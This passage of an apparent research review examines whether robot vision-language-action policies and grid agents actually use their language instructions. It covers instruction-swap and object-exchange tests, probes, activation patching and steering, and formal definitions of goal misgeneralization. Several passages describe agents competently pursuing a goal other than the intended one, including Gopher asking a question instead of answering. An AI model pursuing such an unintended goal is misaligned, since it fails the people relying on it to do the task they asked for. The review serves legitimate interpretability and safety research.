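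Li and colleagues also examined whether the color word affected the robot's first movements. Changing "red" to "blue" clearly altered these movements in nine of the twelve policies, but a movement can change without heading toward the named block. The researchers therefore swapped the red and blue blocks and changed the color word at the same time, so the named block was still in the same place. A policy that heads for the named block should then move as it did before.

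Only LingBot-VA fully passed this test. Its joint movements differed by 0.039 radians on average, the same amount as between two repeats of one condition. π0.5 partly passed. In most other policies, the first movement mainly followed the new layout.

### Letting an agent choose the object

If the policies fail mainly because they don't choose the correct object, supplying the correct choice should help. Li and colleagues tested this with DM0.5, a policy. In the three scenes they used, there was no starting state from which it had followed every instruction.

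They first amplified the effect of the instruction, as Fang and colleagues do with counterfactual action guidance. At all three strengths they tried in the three-color scene, DM0.5 still didn't follow every instruction from any state.

They then had the GPT-6 agent read the instruction and move the robot's open gripper to the right object without grasping it. DM0.5 took control from that position, with the same instruction.

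| Scene | DM0.5 alone | Agent chooses, DM0.5 executes | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colors | 0 of 10 states | 7 of 10 | 3.7% |
| "Not red" and "not blue" | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 25% |
| Second from left | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.7% |

Across the three scenes, the number of successful episodes rose from 35 to 66 out of 80. The agent had brought the gripper to the right object in all 80, so the remaining failures occurred after DM0.5 took over.

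DM0.5 could therefore often finish the task once something else had chosen the object. But the agent left the gripper right beside the requested object, so DM0.5 may have grasped whatever was closest, and the result doesn't show that it had begun to use the instruction. Li and colleagues describe the test as an illustration because it involved one policy and three scenes.

### Physical robots and different training data

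Li and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, but physical robots show the same kind of failure. Jiang and colleagues swapped instructions on real robot arms in six scenes, each with six objects. π0.5 went for the object in the original instruction in 80.8% of trials and for the newly named one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a broader test on a physical robot, with 59 instructions and 295 trials. In that test, a trial counts as following the instruction only if the robot reaches the named object or destination and no other.

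A more serious limit is that RoboTwin's block tasks never required a choice between objects, so ManipScope can't show how the same policies would have behaved if trained on tasks that did. InstructMove, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, provides demonstrations that do require a choice. After fine-tuning on 100 of them per task, π0.5 did nearly as well with kinds of object left out of the fine-tuning as with familiar ones.

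Requiring a choice does not always make a policy use the instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a small test on a real robot with six tasks and one fixed arrangement of four objects, so only the instruction indicated which task to do. The original policy, VLA-Adapter, made the same movement for every task and never succeeded. A modified version, designed to make better use of the language features, succeeded in 50% of trials with the usual instructions and 40% with new wordings.

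### Exchanging the objects as well

A policy can pass an instruction swap without having learned what the words mean if the test names only objects in places where requested objects stood during training. In LIBERO-Object's training tasks, the requested object always stood in one of two places. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction to name the object in the other place, the policies π0.5 and StarVLA moved it first in at least 99 of 100 runs. When they named an object anywhere else, π0.5 moved it first in 49 of 400 runs and StarVLA in none. Both usually went to the place where the named object had stood when it was the requested object in training.

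Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 switched less often on these tasks, approaching the newly named object in 13.0% of trials, compared with about 30% calculated from Li and colleagues' counts. The studies measured choices differently and may have used different fine-tuned versions of the model.

Swapping the objects' positions shows whether a policy has tied a name to a place. Suppose a red block starts on the left and a blue one on the right. The table shows which block a policy would choose under five possible rules.

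| Rule | "Red", original places | "Blue", original places | "Red", places exchanged | "Blue", places exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the named color | red | blue | red | blue |
| Always choose red | red | red | red | red |
| Always go left | red | red | blue | blue |
| Go left for "red", right for "blue" | red | blue | blue | red |
| Confuse red with blue every time | blue | red | blue | red |

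In the original places, a policy that goes left for "red" looks perfect. After the exchange, it is wrong every time.

Li and colleagues ran this paired test on π0.5 and Motus, another policy that predicts video, using 20 arrangements of a red, a blue and a green block. π0.5 first touched the requested block in 69 of 80 trials and was right in all four conditions for 12 of the 20 arrangements. Motus was right in 32 of 80 trials and was not right in all four conditions for any arrangement. In 38 of 40 pairs, it touched the same color under both instructions, usually red. Its behavior was closest to the rule "always choose red", but it also touched the blue block more often after the exchange, so position seems to have had some influence.

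Motus's predicted videos contained the same errors. In 77 of the 80 trials, the researchers could tell which block the gripper was approaching in the video, and it was always the block that the robot later touched. In 46 of those trials it was the wrong block, so the error was already present before the arm moved.

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a π0.5 policy that had learned to put fruit on a plate in simulation. When they named a different fruit, the robot still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. When they kept the instruction but swapped the requested fruit with another object, the robot grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for where that fruit had been. Both results are consistent with a policy that always goes to the same place, though the count of 3 may leave out episodes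 in which the robot reached the right fruit but failed to grasp it.

### Separating misperception from disregard

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong choice alone doesn't show whether a policy misperceived the objects or disregarded the instruction, but their results narrow this down in some cases. RoboTwin scatters the blocks at random over an area of 56 by 13 cm, so a policy can't find the smallest one by going to a fixed place. Yet the eight policies moved the smallest block first in 145 of the 160 runs that requested the largest. They could evidently distinguish it from the others, by its size or perhaps by how easy it was to grasp, so poor perception probably doesn't explain their failure to pick up the largest block.

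The case is less clear when a policy shows no stable preference, because one that can't tell red from blue may choose much like one that ignores both words. To help distinguish them, researchers could make the objects easier to tell apart, for example by replacing the blue block with a large white box, and then ask for each object in turn. Misperception should then cause fewer errors, while a policy that ignores the instruction should still fail to switch objects when the request changes.

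Another test would be to swap the colors of two objects with different shapes. Suppose a room contains a red key and a blue ball, and the researchers repaint them as a blue key and a red ball. An agent told to "go to the red thing" should switch from the key to the ball, while an agent told to "go to the key" should still go to the key. If the agent misperceives only color, it should fail the first request but pass the second. If it ignores the instruction, it will go to the same object for both requests in each version of the room. An agent that has mislearned the word "red" could produce the same results as one that misperceives color, so telling them apart would require evidence from inside the network.

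## Looking inside the policy: information that is present but not used

An agent that goes to the wrong object may still have information about the right one in its network. To find out, researchers read the network's activations with probes and change them with activation patching. Studies of robot policies have found information that a probe can read but that seems to have little effect on the robot's movements.

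### Reading information with a probe

Suppose researchers want to use a probe to find out whether the red-key agent's network represents which side of the room the named object is on. They run the agent in many rooms, record the activations of one layer and label each recording "left" or "right". They then train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest, without changing the agent. A linear probe calculates a score

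s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the number b. A positive score means "left" and a negative one means "right".

High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but the agent may not use it. Suppose the layer has only two activations. The first, h₁, is 1 if the named object usually stood on the left in training and −1 if it stood on the right. The second, h₂, is 1 if the object is on the left now and −1 if it is on the right. The rest of the network chooses a direction by computing

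turn = 1 · h₁ + 0 · h₂

A probe can locate the object every time by reading h₂, but the agent always goes to the object's usual place.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction mathematically in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Probing tests whether a policy's activations contain enough information to predict a physical quantity, such as an object's position after a movement. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes that quantity through the robot's actions. They point out that a successful probe doesn't show what steering would do.

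### Testing what the information does

Activation patching means copying internal activations from one run of a network into another to see what they cause. In the red-key room, it would take three runs:

1. Run the agent with "go to the red key" and record its activations.
2. Run it in the same room with "go to the green box".
3. Repeat the green-box run, but replace the activations of one layer with those from the red-key run, and let the rest of the network continue as usual.

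If the agent now heads for the red key, the copied activations influence its choice. Researchers usually express the effect of patching layer ℓ as

effect(ℓ) = M(patched at ℓ) − M(not patched)

where M is some measure of the output. If M is the probability of stepping toward the red key, and patching raises it from 0.1 to 0.8, the effect is 0.7. In the example with two activations, patching h₁ can turn the agent around, while patching h₂ does nothing.

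The result depends on where the patch goes. Near the end of the network, the activations may already specify the movement, so copying them can reproduce a movement without revealing how the network chose it.

### OpenVLA's actions under new instructions

*STAGE* (Jin, Liang and Shen, 2026) looks for unused information in OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy. Its benchmark, SAT-Bench, takes single moments from LIBERO tasks, swaps the instruction, and compares the policy's next action under the two instructions.

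In 600 cases, the new instruction named a different object, such as a ramekin instead of a black bowl. In another 600, it described the target by its position, as in "the object to the right of the black bowl", without naming it. A separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, identified the new target in 100% of the named cases and 95.8% of the described ones. OpenVLA's action changed more than it normally would for a paraphrase in only 6.8% of the named cases and 7.7% of the described ones.

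An OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers, for the gripper's movement, its rotation and whether it opens or closes. To compare two actions a and a′, Jin and colleagues divide the difference in each number by that number's standard deviation σ and combine the results:

D = √( Σ_i ((a_i − a′_i) / σ_i)² )

They measured D for 600 paraphrased instructions and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so 5% of the paraphrases exceed it. A policy that reacted no more to a new target than to a new wording would therefore score about 5%, and OpenVLA's 6.8% is barely higher.

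OpenVLA's action did change when the instruction named a new target, but it changed almost as much when the instruction was only paraphrased. The median D was 1.20 for a new target and 1.07 for a paraphrase. A comparison without a threshold gives a similar result. In a random pairing of a target change with a paraphrase, the target change alters the action more 57.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

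The share of large changes was still only 5.2% in the 496 named cases where the directions to the two objects differed by more than 30 degrees. So although the correct action might change very little when the objects lie in nearly the same direction, that explains little here.

### Which object the action points toward

An action can change without pointing toward the right object, so SAT-Bench also checks its direction. If v is the gripper's movement, the check computes

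c_new = cos(v, direction to the new target)
c_old = cos(v, direction to the other object)

The action counts as aligned if c_new exceeds c_old by more than a set margin, wrong if c_old exceeds c_new by more than that margin, and unclear otherwise. Suppose the new target is straight ahead and the other object is 60 degrees to the right. If the gripper moves 20 degrees to the right, c_new is 0.94 and c_old is 0.77, so the movement points more toward the new target.

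Qwen identified the right target and the policy's action was aligned with it in 311 (51.8%) of the 600 cases with described targets. In 264 (44.0%), Qwen was right but the action was wrong or unclear. Qwen chose the wrong target in the remaining 25 (4.2%).

The 44.0% shows that the policy often failed to move toward a target that another model could identify. But the 51.8% is weak evidence that the policy followed the instruction in the other cases. Its action rarely changed much when the instruction changed, so it would probably have made many of the aligned movements under a different instruction too.

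### What OpenVLA itself represents

Qwen's scores of 100% and 95.8% show that the image and instruction contained enough information to identify the target, but not that OpenVLA had identified it. When Jin and colleagues asked OpenVLA for the target in 20 cases, it gave the new target only once. They don't treat this as evidence that OpenVLA had failed to identify the target, since a model trained to produce actions may no longer answer questions reliably.

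They therefore trained linear probes on OpenVLA's own activations. For named targets, the probes identified the target every time, even when the model received no image, so they may simply have been decoding the name in the instruction.

The described targets are a better test because the instruction doesn't name the object. Probes recovered the new target in all 180 test pairs, compared with 59.4% when the model received only the words and 65.6% when it received the wrong images. OpenVLA's activations therefore combined the words with information from the image. Its action changed by more than the threshold in only 9.4% of the same pairs.

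This is the study's best evidence that OpenVLA itself had information it didn't use. But the benchmark reuses a few pairs of objects, so a probe might learn which answer goes with a phrase in a certain kind of scene even if the network hasn't located the object. Jin and colleagues also report perfect probe accuracy on 100 cases where the image was essential, but they selected those cases partly because the probe had succeeded on them.

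Another test used activation patching, which copied one middle layer's activations from the run with the new instruction into the run with the old one. Patching changed the action by more than the threshold in 7% of 100 cases, compared with 8% when the instruction itself was changed. Because the new instruction barely affected the action, the patch had little effect to reproduce, so the test can't show where in the network the information stops having an effect.

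### Whether one action can reveal a choice

A robot might start with the same movement whichever object it is going to pick up, and turn toward the right one later. To check this, Jin and colleagues ran a LIBERO-trained version of OpenVLA for 20 steps from 300 starting states, once with the original instruction and once with the new one. The arm approached the new target in 69.7% of runs with the new instruction and in 79.7% of runs with the original one. So the new instruction didn't reliably redirect the arm over 20 steps either.

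The first action helped predict where the arm would go. The arm approached the new target in 87.2% of runs when the first action pointed toward it, and still did so in 57.1% of runs when the first action pointed toward the other object. A single action is therefore useful evidence across many runs, but it can't establish which object the robot has chosen in a particular run.

### Why Octo responds more

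Octo, another openly available robot policy, changed its actions far more often than OpenVLA. The direction figures below come from the cases with described targets.

| | OpenVLA | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Action changed beyond the threshold, named targets | 6.8% | 42.7% |
| Action changed beyond the threshold, described targets | 7.7% | 37.5% |
| Action pointed toward the requested object | 54.5% | 57.2% |
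| Action pointed toward the other object | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Direction unclear | 17.0% | 3.5% |

Octo was much more responsive but only slightly more likely to move toward the requested object. Fewer of its actions were unclear, but most of that drop was matched by more actions toward the wrong object. It did better when the objects were at least 45 degrees apart, with 79.5% of its actions aligned, but there were only 44 such cases.

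Jin and colleagues don't explain why Octo responds more. The scoring may contribute, because each policy has its own threshold, which is lower for a policy whose actions vary less between paraphrases. With described targets, the threshold was 2.06 for Octo and 2.70 for OpenVLA. The comparison without a threshold would avoid this problem, but for Octo they report it only on recordings from real robots. There, a new instruction changed the action more than a paraphrase did 92.9% of the time. Those new instructions could specify a different task, and the recordings lacked the object positions needed to check the direction.

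### Checking actions before the robot moves

If a separate model can identify the target, it can also check the policy's actions. Jin and colleagues built VISA to do this. Qwen reads the instruction and the image and fills in a short form that records the target, whether it exists, and which actions the instruction allows or forbids. If the robot shouldn't act, VISA withholds the policy's action. Otherwise it lets the action through and can use the direction check to flag an action that points toward the wrong object.

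When the instruction was blank, impossible or negated, OpenVLA's action stayed close to its usual one in 92.7% of cases. VISA reduced this to 2.8% and still let through 94.0% of normal commands. The ones it blocked all involved drawers or cabinets. VISA withheld the action for only 78.0% of 300 invalid instructions with more varied wording. Simply asking Qwen whether to act raised this to 87.0%, but let through far more of the original invalid instructions than VISA did.

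An extended version of VISA considers several possible actions and picks one that passes the direction check, so every action it picks points toward the target by construction. In a separate test with 100-step runs, the arm approached a wrong object in 60% of runs with VISA and 72% without it. In ten attempts at lifting an object, VISA raised the number of successes from seven to eight, while a simpler correction reached nine. VISA is therefore better at stopping a robot than at redirecting it. VISA also gets the target from Qwen, so its successes don't show that OpenVLA encoded which object was the target.

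### Replaying one task during another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) patched whole episodes rather than single actions in five VLAs. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful run of task A, then put the policy in the scene of task B and overwrote its activations at every step with the recorded ones. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in the part that generates movements.

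Grant and colleagues reasoned that if the recorded activations represent a task such as "pick up the cup", the arm should reach for the cup in the new scene. If they represent a path to fixed coordinates, the arm should repeat its old path. π0.5 repeated the path from task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%.

To decide which path the arm was following, the researchers compared the direction of each action a with the actions from ordinary runs of both tasks:

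Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

A positive value means the action is closer to task A. The main results leave out near-ties, where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Policy | Followed A, near-ties left out | Followed A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the last column also uses the gripper's velocity instead of the full action, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Only π0.5's result is clearly unaffected by how the researchers handled near-ties.

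SmolVLA's lower rate doesn't show that it depends less on fixed coordinates. The 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for overwriting the part that generates movements and 25.6% for overwriting the vision-language part. The researchers also replaced only some of what each layer of SmolVLA passes on, so more of the information about the current scene remained.

They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm, using one task with a plush toy and a bowl and another with blocks to stack. When they injected the block-stacking activations while asking for the plush toy, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, the arm performed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it first reached for the toy but failed to grasp it.

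The researchers then moved the injected task's object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper there and let go. It grasped the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise the gripper closed on nothing.

### Would any policy replay the recording?

Overwriting enough of a late layer would make almost any policy repeat an earlier movement. If researchers replaced a network's final output with a recorded one, the robot would repeat the recorded action even if the network was perfect at finding objects. The experiment with π0.5 comes close to this. The policy turns random noise ε into an action, and overwriting the two layers fixes the change it makes to the noise. The new action is then

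a_new = ε_new + (a_recorded − ε_recorded)

If both runs use the same noise, the two ε terms cancel and the policy produces exactly the recorded action, regardless of the current image and instruction. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation and reused the recorded noise on the real arm, though most of their simulated runs used new noise.

The 50 runs with a moved object therefore show what happens when a robot replays a recording. Without injected activations, the same policy reached the moved object at its new position when asked for it. It could use the camera to find the object, and the injected activations prevented this. Evidence that π0.5 often returns to familiar places on its own has to come from tests of its ordinary behavior.

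The controls tested whether any large disturbance would trigger the old task. Random activations of the same size as the recorded ones made the simulated arm's movements closer to task A than to task B in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. On the real arm, they produced the recorded task in only 1 of 48 runs. The content of the recording therefore matters, not just the size of the disturbance.

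When the recorded steps were played in random order, 47 of 54 episodes still counted as following task A. An arm is unlikely to retrace a path from shuffled steps, so an episode can meet this measure without a faithful replay. By a stricter measure, which compares the shapes of whole paths, π0.5 was closer to task A in 87.0% of 338 episodes with the steps in order.

Injecting only part of the recording is the most direct test of whether overwriting forces the replay. The researchers blended the policy's live activations with the recorded ones:

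h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_recorded

| Share recorded, α | Episodes that followed task A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 |

At α = 0.5, the arm switched tasks even though some live information remained. The recording was blended in at two successive layers. If the second layer roughly preserves the mixture it receives, the live share after both is (1 − α)², which is 56% at α = 0.25 and 25% at α = 0.5. The arm therefore switched at about the point where the recording began to outweigh the live activations, as simple mixing would predict.

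The amount of training data made no difference either. Versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations all followed the injected task in 54 of 54 episodes. One would also expect this if the method itself forces the replay.

### Which changes of wording matter

Wulff and Cangelosi patched one layer at a time in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and changed only the instruction. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations and altered the wording in five ways:

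- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that wasn't in the scene
- removing the instruction entirely

They then copied activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one and measured how this changed the error between the predicted movement and the demonstration.

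Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, and much less to synonyms, general words and absent objects. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect on GR00T N1.7 as using a synonym. GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to changed nouns than to changed verbs, while π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs. The effects were concentrated in the early layers of GR00T N1.7 and in the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

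Some of these comparisons are less certain for π0.5. Patching every layer separately is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used a faster estimate called attribution patching:

effect(ℓ) ≈ (h_original − h_altered) · ∇M

Here ∇M measures how a small change in each activation would affect the error. In a selection of layers, the correlation between these estimates and the effects measured by real patching was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. With reversed directions, the estimated and measured effects in π0.5 had opposite signs in several layers.

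The researchers caution that their method shows whether and where the words influence the action, but not whether the model interprets them correctly. They always measured the model's error against the original demonstration. If the demonstration puts a mug on the left plate and the altered instruction says "right", a model that correctly turns right makes a larger error than one that ignores the change. A confused model could make the same error. A weak reaction to an instruction that names an absent object shows only that the model kept doing roughly what it did before.

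Grant and colleagues give a clearer example of an instruction that a policy represents but doesn't follow. A probe classified the type of instruction each policy had received, such as normal or negated, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs. The probe may only have detected words such as "don't", so its accuracy doesn't show that π0.5 represented what the negation meant.

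They also replaced the object's name in a fixed scene and found no statistically significant change in where π0.5's arm ended up. When other researchers swapped instructions, π0.5 did change course in some scenes, so this result doesn't mean that object names never affect which object it chooses.

### Steering the choice of object

Early work on steering changed how a robot moved, not which object it chose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and set their activations to a fixed value. Activating the "fast" neurons made the simulated arm move about 28% farther on average than activating the "slow" ones. Concepts from the model's language training could therefore affect its movements, even though its robot training had never labeled movements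 as fast or slow.

Grant and colleagues later steered which task a policy performed. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited the vision-language part of the network, leaving the part that generates movements unchanged. For π0.5, they calculated the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and those for the filler. This gave a single direction d, which they scaled and added at each word's position in an early layer:

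h_new = h + ρ‖h‖d

Here d has length 1, ‖h‖ is the size of the original activations and ρ sets the strength of the edit.

With this edit, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. It completed 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random edit of the same size, and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. This experiment is better evidence than the replay experiment of how a policy selects its goal, because the policy still had to generate the movements from the current scene.

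However, the edit came from successful runs in the same scene, so it restored a goal the policy could already pursue there. It also made up for a missing instruction, which is easier than overriding a habit or a competing instruction. And because the ten tasks share a familiar scene, the edit could have selected a familiar place instead of an object.

Other researchers have steered object choice more directly. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to do this with π0.5 on a real robot given an empty instruction. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Buurmeijer and colleagues also changed which object π0.5 chose, by making the smallest edit to its activations needed to produce the desired reading on a linear probe. In their case, the information the probe read could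 influence the robot's choice.

Grant and colleagues also describe work by Quanyi Li, who found that the earlier policy π0 links objects' names to the places where those objects stood in its demonstrations. In such a policy, an edit that strengthens the signal for a name could still send the arm to the object's usual place instead of to the object itself, as amplifying the instruction did when the alphabet soup had moved.

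## What the definitions of goal and capability failure say about a wrong object

Evidence from inside a network can help show what an agent had registered when it walked to the red ball. Whether the walk counts as a capability failure or a goal failure also depends on how one defines those terms.

Langosco and colleagues, who ran the coin experiment, define goal misgeneralization by behavior. The intended objective is the reward the designers train for, and the behavioral objective is the reward the agent appears to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also starts from behavior but adds a test of what the agent could have done. Ngo and colleagues give an informal version of the distinction and separately define what it means for an agent to represent a goal internally.

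| Source | Goal misgeneralization occurs when | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | The agent earns little reward in a new setting because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward | Behavior |
| Shah and colleagues | The agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior fits another goal instead | Behavior, and the effect of brief retraining |
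| Ngo and colleagues | The agent's behavior in the new setting competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one | Behavior, though their definition of an internal goal also requires knowing how the agent chooses |

### Goal-seekers and devices

To make "acts capably" precise, Langosco and colleagues borrow a method from Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The method compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where something went. It may have been a goal-seeker pursuing some reward R, or a device d, which follows a fixed rule for turning what it observes into a move. Since the observer knows neither R nor d, each explanation averages over many candidates:

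p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the observer's prior probability for each candidate. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if, in the new setting, its reward is low and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its trajectories.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a grid with four colored balloons. It classified systems that ran in circles or turned whenever they met a wall as devices. It classified a system that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

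Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on scripted behavior in a 20-by-20 grid. One script always walked to where the goal used to be, and the method gave it a 99.99% probability of being a goal-seeker. Another script, which wandered mostly at random until it happened on a familiar path, got 6.7%. The calculation can therefore separate the two kinds of failure in a simple case, although neither script was a trained network.

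### The walk to the red ball

Suppose the red ball is two cells to the right of the agent and two cells up. Six shortest paths lead to the ball, each four steps long. The episode ends when the agent touches an object. The agent is told to go to the red key, but it takes one of these six paths and touches the ball, so it earns no reward.

The candidate goals are the red ball, the blue key, the green box and the red key, each with a probability of 1/4. A goal-seeker picks at random among the shortest paths to its goal and steers around other objects. Only a seeker of the ball would have made this walk, so

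p_agt = 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24

Let the only device be a random walker that chooses among four moves at each step. Then

p_dev = (1/4)⁴ = 1/256

The walk is about 11 times as likely if the agent is a goal-seeker as if it is not. An observer who began with even odds would now put the probability that the agent is a goal-seeker at 91%. The reward is also low, so the walk fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, with "reach the red ball" as the behavioral objective.

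This example is simplified. It uses one episode instead of the average the definition requires, assumes that goal-seekers never make mistakes, and uses a random walker to represent every possible device. Orseau and colleagues allow for goal-seekers that err at an unknown rate and for devices that react to the cell ahead and to their own last move. For an agent that starts out facing right and walks two steps right and two up, their formulas give at least 1/80 for goal-seekers and 1/240 for devices. The probability that the agent is a goal-seeker is then at least 75%.

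Whether a walk counts as goal-directed can depend on the list of candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues treated every accessible square as a possible goal. With 100 equally likely squares, the goal-seeking explanation would give the same four-step walk a probability of 1/600, which is lower than the random walker's 1/256, so the walk would no longer count as goal-directed. A longer walk would count again. There are 70 shortest paths to a ball four cells right and four up, so the goal-seeking explanation would give an eight-step walk to it a probability of 1/7,000, compared with 1/65,536 for the random walker.

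Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer and call it a subjective probability. Langosco and colleagues say their definition is limited in practice because it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals and because large environments require a lot of computation.

Researchers can use a simpler check when they already suspect a particular wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on the suspected goal, which they never used in training, and in rooms where the suspected and intended goals call for the same behavior. An agent that does well on both tests but badly on the intended goal has evidently kept its skills. In the red-key room, researchers could likewise count how often the agent reaches the nearest red thing.

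### The same verdict for a misread ball

Suppose instead the agent was looking for the red key and mistook the ball for a key. It takes the same walk as before, so both probabilities are unchanged, and the behavior still counts as goal misgeneralization under the definition.

The calculation can't represent the possibility that the agent was seeking the red key and mistook the ball for it, because each candidate goal is a reward based on the true state of the room, and each goal-seeker is assumed to know where its goal is. Langosco and colleagues write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function. Telling a ball from a key doesn't clearly belong to either category.

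Under the extra condition that Shah and colleagues impose, a perceptual error can be either goal misgeneralization or a capability failure, depending on how easily training corrects it. They count an agent as capable of a task if it would do the task well after tuning that is brief compared with learning from scratch, such as a new prompt or a little fine-tuning. Researchers could fine-tune the red-key agent on a few rooms where a red ball is closer than the red key. If it soon learned to pass the ball, the original mistake would be goal misgeneralization. If it had to learn the difference between balls and keys almost from nothing, the mistake would be a capability failure. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and they don't say how quick the tuning has to be.

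Their examples of both kinds of failure include perceptual problems. When they flipped an agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a capability failure. They also discuss an image classifier that labeled any animal in snow a wolf, and interpret this as goal misgeneralization, with detecting snow as the goal. Unlike the flipped agent's movements, the classifier's outputs still followed a consistent rule. But a classifier doesn't pursue anything, so its "goal" only describes what its outputs track.

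In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, the goal is stated in words. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, and told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" They say its goal was to ask at least one question before answering. It could also have misunderstood the instruction. Their definition doesn't distinguish these two explanations, because it doesn't require the model to represent a goal.

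### Looking for the goal inside the agent

Ngo and colleagues say that an agent plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects behavior by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes the agent favors. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models:

- a state model, q(s_t | o_≤t, a_<t), which estimates the current state from past observations and actions
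- a transition model, p(s_t | s_t−1, a_t−1), which predicts how an action will change the state
- a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), which predicts the reward in a state

PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and favors those with the highest predicted reward. A version that followed instructions would also have to give the instruction to the reward model. Such an agent could reach the red ball because of an error in generating the sequences, predicting their outcomes or predicting their reward.

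| Model at fault | What happens inside the agent | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| State model | It records a red key where the ball is | Misperception |
| Transition model | It wrongly predicts that the path to the ball leads to the key | Wrong prediction |
| Reward model | It gives a high score to reaching anything red | Wrong goal |

In an agent built this way, misidentifying a key is an error in the agent's model of the scene, and its standard for success can still be correct. The behavioral calculation gives the same result for all three rows.

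Even here the parts aren't fully independent, because the reward model gets information about the room only through the state model. If the state model gives red balls and red keys the same code, the reward model can't score them differently. Improving the state model might not be enough to fix the agent, since the reward model has never been trained to tell them apart.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap in agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Estimating this is a matter of capability because it depends on the agent's knowledge of its own abilities. But a wrong estimate can also make the agent favor a bad target, so correcting it reduces both capability and goal failures.

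### Networks with no such separation

Most of the language-guided policies in the grid and robot experiments are single networks trained to produce actions, with no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues argue that such a network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. They consider it an open question how far existing networks do this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't uniquely split a policy into a planning method and a reward function, even after seeing the agent act in many environments. For example, an agent that goes to the ball could be seeking it and planning well, or trying to avoid it and choosing the worst actions for that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem in general, so the observer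 has to add assumptions about how the agent plans. If the agent may also misperceive the room, its perception is another unknown.

Evidence from inside a model may help distinguish goal failures from capability failures. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, and it identified about 70% of the cells correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

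An internal definition requires this kind of evidence, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it seem. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 82.5%). When Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the positions they had probed, the model's choice of action didn't change, so the map they decoded may not be the one that guided its moves.

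When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the same model also picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its prompt. If so, the model went to the wrong object without misreading the grid.

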